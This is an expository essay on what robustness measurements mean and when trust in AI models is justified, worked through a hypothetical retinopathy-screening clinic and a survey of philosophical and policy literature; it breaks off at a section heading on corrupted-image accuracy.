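# Robustness measurements and justified trust in deployed AI models

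## What do "robust" and "trustworthy AI" mean?

Developers train a machine learning model on many cases with known answers so that it can produce answers for new ones. Robustness is the model's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Models often do well in the developer's tests but worse in use, because the conditions are different. Researchers measure robustness by changing the inputs or the setting and recording how well the model still performs. Policy documents use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI systems that meet a list of requirements, such as robustness, safety, fairness and respect for privacy.

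Suppose an eye clinic wants to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A supplier offers an image classifier that sorts photographs of the retina into "refer to a specialist" and "no referral needed", and describes it as "92% robust". The clinic has to decide whether to use it.

The clinic is hypothetical, but *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a real case that raises the same concern. A retinopathy model had matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

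The supplier's figure could mean that the classifier was right on 92% of the altered photographs, that it kept 92% of its ordinary accuracy, or that its answer stayed the same, right or wrong, on 92% of the photographs after they were altered. In the second case, a classifier that is right on 90% of clean images would be right on about 83% of altered ones. The clinic also doesn't know what the supplier altered, how severely, or whether anyone decided beforehand that 92% would be good enough. A missed case, which can lead to a patient losing their sight, is also a more serious mistake than a needless referral, which mostly wastes time.

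### Four places to fill

Freiesleben and Grote, two researchers at the University of Tübingen, argue that "robust" is incomplete when it describes a single thing, much as "taller" is incomplete without "than whom". On their definition, a *target* is robust to a *modifier* if interventions on the modifier, within a stated *domain*, do not change the target by more than a stated *tolerance*. They also give it as a formula:

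for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, while d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M = m), which comes from the study of causation, means setting the modifier to m. Robustness requires that the target would stay stable under every such intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out, so a claim of robustness usually covers more than has been tested.

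For the clinic, the four places might look like this:

| Place | Question | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable? | Sensitivity: the share of patients with retinopathy whom the classifier flags (90% in the supplier's own test) |
| Modifier | What changes? | The conditions under which staff take the photographs |
| Domain | Over what range? | Either of the clinic's two cameras, in a bright room or a dim one |
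| Tolerance | How much change is acceptable? | At most 5 percentage points |

Suppose the clinic tries all four combinations of camera and room and finds sensitivities of 90%, 89%, 88% and 78%. The classifier fails the test, because the formula has to hold for every condition in the domain and the last sensitivity is 12 points below the supplier's figure. The average would have passed, since it is a little over 86%, less than 4 points below that figure. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, the practice of estimating how uncertain a model's results are, in which likely conditions count for more than unlikely ones. If the old camera and the dim room rarely occur together, the expected loss is small, but the classifier is still not robust over the domain the clinic chose. The clinic would want to know both the expected loss and whether the classifier is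 robust.

Once the four places in Freiesleben and Grote's definition are filled, robustness either holds or it doesn't. "92% robust" must therefore be a measurement of something other than robustness, such as a level of accuracy or a share of images, that somebody still has to compare with a tolerance.

Taken literally, the definition has two awkward consequences. The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a classifier whose sensitivity *rises* by 8 points on the newer camera also breaks the 5-point tolerance. Counting only losses easily fixes this. A more serious problem is that a classifier that never refers anybody has a sensitivity of zero under all four conditions and is therefore perfectly stable. Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness is relative to a starting point, and reply that the analysis only becomes meaningful once a model performs well under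 its original conditions. That seems right, but it means the clinic needs to set a minimum level of performance as well as a tolerance.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated behaviour, under specified conditions, according to a stated acceptance criterion. The acceptance criterion is the level that a result must reach, and the clinic should set it before the test. For example, the clinic could check the claim that "with either camera, in either room, the classifier flags at least 85% of patients who have retinopathy." A rival product that flags 70% of these patients in every setting would meet the tolerance but fail this criterion.

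The two places that need the most thought are what *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first requires choosing a metric, and the right metric depends on which errors do the most harm. The paper notes that when a filter picks out safe videos for children, it is better to lose some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through, so the filter needs high precision, the share of selected videos that really are safe. A shop that wants to catch shoplifters may put up with false alarms and care more about recall (also called sensitivity), the share of real cases caught. The clinic's needs are closer to the shop's. A supplier's report of stable overall accuracy tells the clinic little, because when few patients have the disease, accuracy can hold steady while the classifier misses many of them.

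What a model should be robust to depends on the application. Tamponi and colleagues mention changes in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose for medical scans, and typing errors and substituted words for text. They also report that a technical document from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines robustness as maintaining performance under *any* circumstances. No model can meet this definition. Freiesleben and Grote point out that every model's performance drops under some conditions of use, so a domain that covers everything makes little sense.

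### Accuracy, generalisation and reliability

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right on a given set of cases. Generalisation, in the usual statistical sense, is good performance on new cases from the same source as the training data. If the classifier learned from one hospital's photographs and does well on that hospital's next thousand patients, it generalises. Robustness concerns performance when the source itself changes, for example when the photographs come from another clinic with different cameras or patients. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use.

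Some sources don't separate robustness from generalizability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "robustness or generalizability" a single definition. In *Trustworthy AI*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) treat the two as overlapping, since coping with distribution shift is a problem for both. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but it can change what a reported figure means. According to Tamponi and colleagues, some work on computer vision has used "robustness" for plain performance on test images that the developer held back from training. If a supplier follows that usage, "92% robust" means 92% accurate on unmodified images.

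NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. A classifier that works every day for two years with the same camera in the same clinic room is reliable, but it may still fail when the clinic replaces the camera.

These qualities also don't always improve together. Li and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to withstand deliberate manipulation lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data. A supplier may have raised its model's robustness score in a way that causes more mistakes on good photographs, so the clinic should ask for both robustness and accuracy figures.

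### One photograph or all of them

Robustness can also apply to a single answer, rather than to performance across many answers. This is called local robustness, or robustness around one input. For example, a model is locally robust on one patient's photograph if no change of a stated size would switch its output from "refer" to "no referral needed". Tamponi and colleagues give an example from language models, a "maximal safe radius" around a given text within which no substitution of words changes the classification.

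Global robustness would require the same stability around every photograph that anyone could give the model. A classifier with two possible answers cannot fully achieve this for images, because a tiny change will switch its answer on some photographs between a clear "refer" and a clear "no referral needed". In practice, developers check each photograph in a test set and report the share that pass. If the 92% was calculated this way, it describes those photographs, and applying it to the next patient requires a separate inference.

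A model's performance can also stay the same while its answers change. Suppose that dimming the light makes the classifier wrong about five patients it had classified correctly and right about five it had misclassified. Its accuracy is unchanged, but ten patients have received a different answer. An answer can also be stable and wrong, and some changes *should* alter the output. To be useful, a classifier that ignores a speck of dust must still respond to a new haemorrhage in the retina.

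### Natural change and deliberate attack

Poor light, a new camera and an ageing patient population are natural changes, meaning that nobody designed them to cause errors. An adversarial attack is a manipulation designed to make a model produce the wrong output. Freiesleben and Grote describe a medical case in which noise invisible to humans leads a model to classify moles as malignant with high confidence.

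Natural change and attacks call for different tests. For natural change, a tester collects or imitates the conditions that the clinic expects. For an attack, the tester must first write down a threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, and then search for the most damaging manipulation. A classifier may withstand a thousand random specks and still fail on one carefully chosen pattern. Owotogbe and colleagues state the general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

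Which of them matters depends on how the model is used. Freiesleben and Grote think protection against attack can be pivotal for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. The clinic may reasonably decide that nobody has a motive to tamper with its photographs, though an insurer who pays claims based on the same photographs might decide otherwise.

Besides natural and hostile changes, there are changes that the model itself causes. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide which COVID patients to treat first. Some high-risk patients and some people who distrust algorithms stay away, so the hospital applies the model to a different population from the one it was trained for. A test that the supplier ran before deployment would not include this shift.

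### The model and the system around it

The supplier's figure presumably applies only to the model, but the clinic would use a system that also includes cameras, software, a network connection, and staff who follow some rule when a photograph turns out badly. Li and colleagues sort weaknesses into those of data, algorithms and systems. As an example of a system weakness, they note that a very high-resolution image can make an imperfect recognition system hang. Testing the model on blurred pictures would not reveal this problem. Owotogbe and colleagues add that failures can arise from interactions among components, which makes it hard to know when a test of the model alone is enough.

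In the clinic the difference could be large. Suppose 100 patients come in, the software rejects 25 photographs as too dark to grade, and the classifier gets 69 of the remaining 75 right. The model is then 92% accurate on the photographs it graded, but the screening service has given correct results to 69% of patients. What happens to the 25 patients whose photographs were rejected depends on whether a nurse retakes the picture, sends them to a specialist or sends them home, none of which is part of the model.

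### Where "trustworthy AI" comes from

Much of the current policy vocabulary goes back to the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented in April 2019. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, the last "from a technical perspective while taking into account its social environment". The group set out seven requirements. One is technical robustness and safety, and the other six concern human control over the system, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of different people, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. In July 2020 the group turned all seven into a checklist that developers and users of AI can use to assess themselves.

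"Robust" appears twice in the guidelines, and both times it covers more than stability under change. The requirement of technical robustness and safety includes security, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. In its explanation, which the European project PANELFIT reproduces, the group describes systems that "reliably behave as intended", even when their environment changes or other agents act against them. A fallback plan involves the clinic as much as the software, so a supplier could not show by testing the classifier alone that this requirement is met.

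The American counterpart is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary. Version 1.0, from January 2023, remains the published text, and NIST is revising it. One reason, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), is that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not concern robustness. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion document on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

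Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: "valid and reliable", safe, "secure and resilient", accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Robustness is not a separate characteristic. NIST discusses it alongside accuracy under "valid and reliable", which it treats as a necessary condition for the others. NIST's concept of robustness also includes limiting potential harm to people in unexpected settings, which no accuracy score captures. Adversarial examples appear under "secure and resilient". The Europeans therefore treat accuracy as part of robustness, while NIST lists the two side by side and covers attacks mostly under a different characteristic. A supplier who writes "meets the robustness requirement" should specify whose requirement it means.

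Both documents nevertheless treat robustness as one component of trustworthiness among several. A classifier could keep its sensitivity in every room and with every camera and still leak patients' records or serve one ethnic group worse than another. NIST warns that addressing the characteristics one by one will not ensure a trustworthy system, since they usually involve trade-offs. Li and colleagues make the same point about combining separate technical improvements, noting that pursuing fairness, for instance, may reduce accuracy and robustness for some groups.

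"Trustworthy AI" in this sense is a list of requirements that doesn't define trust in a model. Reliance is acting on a model's output as if it were correct, whatever one thinks of the model. Trust is the willingness to rely on a model, often without checking each output, when its failure could harm the person relying on it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a model and its operators that make such trust appropriate. A doctor who doubts the classifier but has forty patients waiting may rely on it without trusting it. A colleague may trust it because of the 92% figure in the brochure. That trust has little justification, because justified trust requires good evidence that the model will do the specific thing it is trusted to do.

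## When is trust in a model justified?

Suppose the supplier retrains the eye classifier and the clinic tests it again with both cameras in both rooms. The sensitivities are now 90%, 89%, 88% and 86%. The classifier loses at most 4 points and stays above the clinic's minimum of 85%, so it passes. A doctor then sees the result "no referral needed" and has to decide whether to send the patient home without looking at the photograph herself.

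Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would justify a doctor in trusting a model. Some look for a causal link between the model's quality and the doctor's trust. Others ask whether a reliable process produced the output, whether the doctor can know that the output is correct, or whether the model does what models of its kind are for. Some critics think a doctor can rely on a classifier but cannot trust it in the proper sense of the word.

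### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that people always trust a model to do something in particular. It calls this expected behaviour a contract and argues that contracts should be explicit. For example, a contract might require a model to flag at least 85% of patients who have retinopathy. On the paper's definition, a person trusts a model with a contract if she believes the model can keep it, sees a risk, and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. Trust is therefore at issue when a loan officer uses an AI credit score knowing that the applicant might default, but not when someone already knows the answer and merely watches the model produce it.

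Even "I trust the model to be correct" is unclear. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A user can still trust it on some kinds of case if it is right more often on those and she can tell which they are. Suppose such a classifier is right on 90% of photographs from a new camera and 10% from an old one, and a clinic uses each camera equally often. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so a clinic that knew only the average would discard it. With a robustness test that reports accuracy separately for each condition, the clinic could use the classifier with the new camera and even reverse its answers for the old one.

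A robustness claim, in Owotogbe and colleagues' sense, is nearly a contract because it specifies the expected behaviour. Jacovi and Miller treat the seven European requirements as sources of further contracts, and think broad trust in a model consists of many such contracts. Passing the test with the cameras supports trust in only one contract.

A user who trusts a model believes it will keep a contract. Jacovi and Miller call this trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine making the model worse at keeping the contract and ask whether the user's trust would fall. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models may go together because well-funded developers tend to build both. But making the model worse would change neither the interface nor the user's trust, so the trust is unwarranted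 even if the model is excellent and never disappoints the user. Jacovi and Miller also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

Suppose a doctor trusts a classifier because the supplier's brochure calls it "92% robust". If the supplier would have printed an impressive number whatever the classifier was like, the doctor's trust has no causal link to how robust the classifier is. A proper robustness test can supply that link. If the classifier got worse in dim rooms, the measured sensitivity would drop, and a doctor who read the result would trust the classifier less.

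This only works if the test itself is sound. Jacovi and Miller distinguish *intrinsic* trust, which arises when a user understands how a model reasons and finds the reasoning acceptable, from *extrinsic* trust, which comes from watching how it behaves. They describe extrinsic trust as, in essence, trust in the evaluation. It rests on three assumptions:

- The data represent what they are supposed to represent, with correct labels and a suitable mix of cases.
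- The conditions will not shift much over time.
- The metric matches the contract, so that a model passes if it can keep the contract and fails if it can't.

Test sets seldom resemble the cases a model handles in use, so they are weak evidence of general performance. Jacovi and Miller point out that testers can still design them to test a specific contract, such as robustness or equal treatment. Data collected after deployment are realistic, but nobody controls which cases turn up, so the clinic might wait months for enough dim photographs of diseased eyes.

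Warranted trust can still be excessive. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), observe that a causal link doesn't determine how much trust is appropriate. They describe a physician who stops checking a medical AI because a new function shows him summary statistics of its training data. They class his trust as warranted but not justified, because he trusts the system more than that information allows. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), trust can also be appropriate without being warranted, since a user can arrive at the right level by accident. The doctor at the clinic needs both the causal link and the right level of trust.

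*Trust in AI* (2022) expresses the amount of trust as a score for each contract. The score is the user's own estimate, given the evidence about the model's behaviour, of how likely the model is to keep that contract. The user then combines the scores with an analysis of risks and consequences to choose a level of human involvement, on a ten-level scale that ends in full independence for the machine. The clinic's robustness result is evidence that raises or lowers a score. The score itself is the estimated chance that the classifier will keep its sensitivity above 85% next year, which is different from the 86% sensitivity measured in last month's test.

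### Trust in a reliable process

Modern classifiers perform far too many steps for anyone to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) address the same difficulty in computer simulations. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. If people had to survey every step to be justified in believing a result, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

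Durán and Formanek's answer, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. He compares it to an espresso machine. A good cup today makes another likely tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, the process is a simulation, so a person's belief in a result is justified if she holds it because a reliable simulation produced it. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the theory to medical AI. Ferrario and Loi report that Durán and Jongsma found the signs of reliability needed adapting to black-box algorithms.

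Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They rank expert knowledge low because experts can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger evidence.

In robustness analysis, a researcher builds several models with substantially different structures, looks for a result they all produce, and then searches for the shared feature that generates it. The term is misleading here because it doesn't mean altering the inputs and watching the output, and changing a model's parameters or starting conditions doesn't count either. In Durán and Formanek's example, epidemiologists compared two simulations of an epidemic, one of individual people in Italy and one of populations linked by travel. When quite different models agree, their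 shared result is less likely to be an artefact of one model's simplifications.

For the eye clinic, the equivalent would be to run five classifiers of different design and see whether they agree about a patient. This could be informative, but classifiers trained on the same photographs may share the same mistakes. The test with two cameras and two rooms is a form of validation, in which a researcher compares a model's results with real-world observations and asks whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use. On this account, a robustness measurement counts as evidence that the process is reliable in the clinic's conditions as well as the supplier's.

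That evidence needs support of its own. Goldman's original theory requires a person's methods to be reliable but doesn't require her to show that they are. Durán and Formanek want researchers to justify the methods they use to establish reliability. They mention a simulation of segregation whose starting positions come from a random number generator. If the generator is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation's results. At the clinic, the measured sensitivity depends on the ophthalmologists who decided which patients had retinopathy, so trusting it requires evidence that they are accurate. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. In practice, the clinic will stop at some widely accepted standard, such as agreement among three specialists.

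In the short 2023 paper *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario objects that computational reliabilism is circular when applied to AI. According to this theory, we should believe that predictions are trustworthy because a reliable system generates them, but its proponents describe reliability as the tendency to generate predictions worthy of trust. Avoiding the circularity requires an independent definition of "worthy of trust".

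One can easily answer the circularity objection by returning to Goldman and defining reliability as a high proportion of correct outputs, which the clinic can measure without mentioning trust. But this definition reduces trustworthiness to accuracy under stated conditions and leaves open which errors matter. Of two equally accurate classifiers, one might err only on borderline photographs that specialists also argue about, while the other might occasionally clear a patient with an obvious haemorrhage.

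Ferrario replaces belief with *credence*, a degree of confidence. He distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness its users perceive, and lets both change over time. A user's credence is justified if it results from an assessment process that usually makes perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. For example, a hospital buyer might assess 50 products and turn out to have had about the right confidence in 45 of them. Her process seems reliable, and if she always insists on robustness tests in local conditions, those tests may be part of the reason. Ferrario acknowledges that a system's actual trustworthiness is generally unknown once it is in use, so somebody would have to keep measuring after each purchase to check the buyer's record.

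### Trust as knowledge

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks reliability is too weak a requirement. In his view, trusting an algorithm means treating its output as sufficient for belief. An algorithm is therefore trustworthy only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct, which takes more than a justified belief that happens to be true.

He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Someone glances at a clock that shows 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The belief is justified, because clocks are usually right, and true, because it is in fact 8:14. But the clock has stopped, and if she had looked a minute later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. She is right by luck, and most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time.

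A machine learning model can be right for a reason unconnected with the truth. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a model that never detects it is right 98% of the time. Vandenburgh compares this to a legal puzzle in which the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city and a bus causes a crash. Blaming Blue Bus would be right in four cases out of five, but a court wouldn't punish the company on that statistic alone, because it has no direct bearing on which bus was involved. He argues that we should likewise know an output is correct before we act on it without further inquiry.

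Vandenburgh makes the requirement more precise with what philosophers call the *safety condition*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers express this with "possible worlds", or ways things might have been. Let w be the actual situation, d(w, w′) how much an alternative w′ differs from it, and ε a limit on that difference. The belief is safe if it is true in every w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the person still holds it. Looking at the clock at 8:15 is one such alternative, and the belief is false there, so it is not safe.

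The condition resembles Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, but it requires true outputs rather than stable ones. A classifier that never refers anybody gives stable outputs, but they are unsafe because even a healthy patient could easily have been sick and received the same answer.

Robustness tests are more relevant to this account than to the others because they create some of the alternatives that safety is about. If a model correctly identifies a gull over water, a tester can show it a warbler in front of the same water. If the model still reports a gull, its earlier correct answer was unsafe, even if the model does well in a world where gulls are usually near water. Vandenburgh's main example is a chest X-ray model that detected Covid partly from the space above patients' shoulders.

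He warns, however, that the distance between two images is a poor measure of the distance between two situations. A patient could easily have sat a few centimetres further to the left, yet almost every pixel might then change. It is far-fetched that a hacker would replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, yet the pixel distance between the copy and the sick patient's X-ray is zero. A supplier who proves that the eye classifier withstands small changes to pixel values may therefore have tested few of the alternatives that matter to the clinic.

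A model can rely on an irrelevant feature and still be safe. Vandenburgh gives an example in which a model has to determine whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input y, which is either 0 or 1. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The model is therefore always right, although an explanation of its output would show y making a difference. A model's use of an irrelevant feature is a reason to test it, but the test may show that the model is safe.

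Vandenburgh argues that a trustworthy model must withstand the changes one expects to meet in deployment. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the detector's Covid diagnoses may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all of them are unsafe, even the correct ones, because each Covid patient could easily have been a SARS patient with the same result. Vandenburgh doesn't require robustness to every conceivable attack. Human judgement lacks it too, since a good enough liar can fool anyone, yet we still learn things from what people tell us. Attacks undermine knowledge only where they are likely, and a hospital can also guard against them by controlling access to its images.

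This seems a sensible way to choose what to test, but requiring knowledge raises a problem. If 1,000 patients are photographed with the old camera in the dim room and 100 of them have retinopathy, the classifier, with a sensitivity of 86%, misses 14. If it also clears 90% of the 900 healthy patients, it returns "no referral needed" 824 times and is wrong in 14 cases, or 1.7%. Vandenburgh suggests that an alternative counts as close if its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold, but doesn't fix the threshold. At 1%, the doctor gains no knowledge from any of the 824 results, and few medical tests would provide any. At 5%, the missed cases no longer prevent her from knowing that a healthy patient is healthy, but knowledge starts to look much like reliability in local conditions.

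A screening clinic also probably doesn't need knowledge, because it acts on risks. It can reasonably send a patient home with a 1.7% chance of disease if she will return for another photograph in a year. Even so, Vandenburgh has shown why the doctor should find out not only the overall error rate but also whether the classifier responds to the retina or to something that merely accompanies disease in the test photographs.

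### Trust and function

Another approach begins with what a model is for. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp understand trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter, 2023) explains how they extend this account to machines. A heart ought to pump blood in the sense that pumping blood is its function, and it malfunctions if it stops. Artefacts can have functions of two kinds. A knife has the *design function* of cutting because its maker intended it to cut. It also has the *etiological function* of cutting because earlier knives cut things, people benefited, and this helps explain why knives still exist. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp generally give priority to the etiological function.

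On this account, an AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet the obligations that its functions create. To be trustworthy in the ordinary sense, it only has to come close enough to that maximum, and how close depends on the context. A cancer detector that miscategorises simple tumours fails to do what such detectors are meant to do.

Robustness fits this account because a disposition concerns what something would do across many situations. The clinic's four sensitivities are a sample of how strongly the classifier is disposed to find retinopathy. The account doesn't specify how wide the range of situations should be. A heart has to pump in normal conditions, but it doesn't malfunction if it stops in a vacuum. If retinopathy classifiers came into use because they worked in well-lit hospitals, it isn't obvious whether a dim village clinic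 counts as normal, and the clinic would have to settle that before it could interpret a failure there.

Carter accepts that artefacts can have such obligations, but his objection concerns which functions count. A cancer detector's function is to represent the world correctly, but the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, and it has a record of recommending conspiracy videos. If every function counts, a recommender that is perfect at holding viewers' attention is maximally trustworthy, which Carter considers unacceptable. If only representational functions count, the account correctly classifies the recommender as untrustworthy, but it does the same with AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system whose function is to write useful computer programs. Carter sees nothing in the account that would distinguish the two systems.

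The recommender also shows a limit of robustness measurements. If it held people's attention equally well in every country, on every device and at every time of day, its developers could truthfully report an excellent robustness score, but that score would give viewers no reason to trust the recommendations. Evaluators have to ask whether users want what a model does before testing whether it keeps doing it.

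### Can anyone trust a machine?

All of these accounts assume that trusting a model makes sense. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the expert group behind the European guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, explain the reasoning behind such criticism. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. We rely on a seat belt, but when we trust a friend we also count on her goodwill or sense of obligation towards us, so she can betray us. AI systems have no goodwill or moral obligations, so the critics conclude that calling them trustworthy or untrustworthy makes no more sense than giving a number a colour. Mark Ryan, another critic, would speak of reliable AI instead.

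Defenders could respond by removing goodwill from the definition. Some philosophers define trust as relying on someone or something with little or no monitoring. Ferrario and Loi adopt this view and trace it through several earlier writers, including Onora O'Neill, who warned in her BBC Reith Lectures that efforts to rebuild public trust through ever tighter controls can endanger it. This definition applies easily to classifiers, so calling for trust in them would not treat them as persons. But it gives the critics a second complaint, because a campaign to increase trust in AI would then be a campaign for people to check AI less, which looks careless about safety.

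Ferrario and Loi's own account offers a way between these. What they recommend is that people stop checking *because* they have a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and because its actual trustworthiness caused that belief. They describe four physicians who use a medical AI:

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy** | Has used it often, learned its error patterns and discussed it with its engineers | Finds it useful but still expects errors that a skilled doctor should catch |
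| **Has no such belief** | Goes by colleagues' superficial praise or an easy interface | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

Two physicians may both trust an AI, but only the one who knows its error patterns is justified in doing so. A robustness measurement can give a doctor good reasons to start trusting the AI, and it can also show her where not to trust it. For example, staff at an eye clinic might examine only a sample of the photographs taken with the two tested cameras, but every photograph from an untested camera on loan from another hospital.

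Checking a model's output is still useful when patients are the ones trusting it. Ferrario and Loi argue that the public often trusts the AI and its user as a pair, and that the user's checks make the pair more reliable. They note the apparent paradox that we can trust AI only if we trust its users not to trust it completely. This answers much of the charge of negligence, but if the doctor examines every photograph, the clinic has gained little from its classifier.

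Zanotti and colleagues defend the concept of trustworthy AI differently, by asking what it is for. They think "reliable" leaves out too much. A system that detects skin cancer may perform very well in tests but do worse on dark skin, and nobody may be able to explain its errors or say who is responsible for them. They find "trustworthy" useful because it covers fairness, transparency and human oversight as well as reliability. They treat trust in AI and trust in people as separate notions with a shared core. In both cases, the trusted party must be reliable, reliability isn't enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable. On this proposal, robustness is necessary for trustworthiness but far from sufficient. A critic could reply that "reliable, fair and transparent" would cover the same qualities without suggesting a friendship between people and AI.

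*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, collects further replies. Trust in a machine may be shorthand for trust in the people who designed and tested it, who do have motives and obligations. Users also often experience their dealings with an AI as trust, even when they know that it isn't a person, and this leaves them open to harm even if "trust" is the wrong word. The paper cites evidence that human-like behaviour can offset the effect of low reliability on users' trust.

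The paper defines trust as justified if it is well founded given the user's evidence, which is close to what the clinic needs. This is separate from whether the trusted party is trustworthy, since a user with good evidence can still be unlucky. For AI assistants, which act on a user's behalf, the paper calls for evidence of both competence and alignment, meaning that the interests of the assistant and its developer don't conflict with the user's. The concern about developers also applies to the classifier, because its supplier wants to sell it and may choose the lighting, cameras and metric that give the best results. A robustness score is evidence of competence, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on who designed the test and what they stood to gain.

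The dispute over the word "trust" matters less to the doctor than it seems. Even if "trust" is the wrong word for her attitude to the classifier, she still has to decide whether to look at the next photograph herself, and the same evidence bears on that decision.

### Does people's trust follow the evidence?

Whether people actually adjust their trust when the evidence changes is a separate question. Jacovi and Miller turn their definition of warrant into an experiment. A researcher measures how much people trust a model, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

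An experiment measures trust only if its task involves some risk and some dependence on the model. Jacovi and Miller sorted seven language datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations, according to how much reading each task demands and whether a wrong answer could hurt anyone. Only two or three qualified. In one of these, the task is to determine whether a medical trial found that a treatment had an effect. Jacovi and Miller also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite having some understanding of the mathematics.

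*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments with a design close to the one Jacovi and Miller later proposed. Laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed as they used it. They measured trust by how often participants switched to the model's answer and by asking them how much they trusted the model. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on the accuracy participants later observed.

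This suggests that experience with a model can correct a supplier's misleading claims, though perhaps less well when the claims are about robustness. Staff who use the eye classifier for a month in a bright room will learn roughly how accurate it is there, at least if they find out the true diagnoses, but not how accurate it is in the dim room. If the supplier's robustness figure is wrong, they may not find out until the conditions change.

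*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased respondents' trust and their willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well a model performs. Whether the added trust is warranted depends on whether bad systems fail the audit, which a survey about scenarios can't establish.

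Neither study gave people a robustness result, so they are only indirect evidence of how a doctor would respond to one. The eye clinic could test this more directly by giving two groups of doctors different versions of the classifier, each with an accurate test report. The first group's version would keep its sensitivity in dim light, while the second group's would drop to 60%. The clinic would then count how often the doctors examine photographs themselves. If their trust follows the evidence, the second group should check many more of the dim photographs than the first group does, and about the same number of the bright ones.

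## What do robustness numbers measure?

A doctor who receives an accurate test report still needs to know what its figure measures. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a robustness metric may be a level of performance under stated conditions, a bound, or the probability that a robustness condition holds. A tester who reports 92% could have blurred the photographs, collected new ones elsewhere, or searched for the most damaging change an attacker could make. These procedures support different conclusions about the classifier.

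Researchers developed most of the standard tests with pictures of everyday things. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes. The formulas used in these tests also work for photographs of retinas.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

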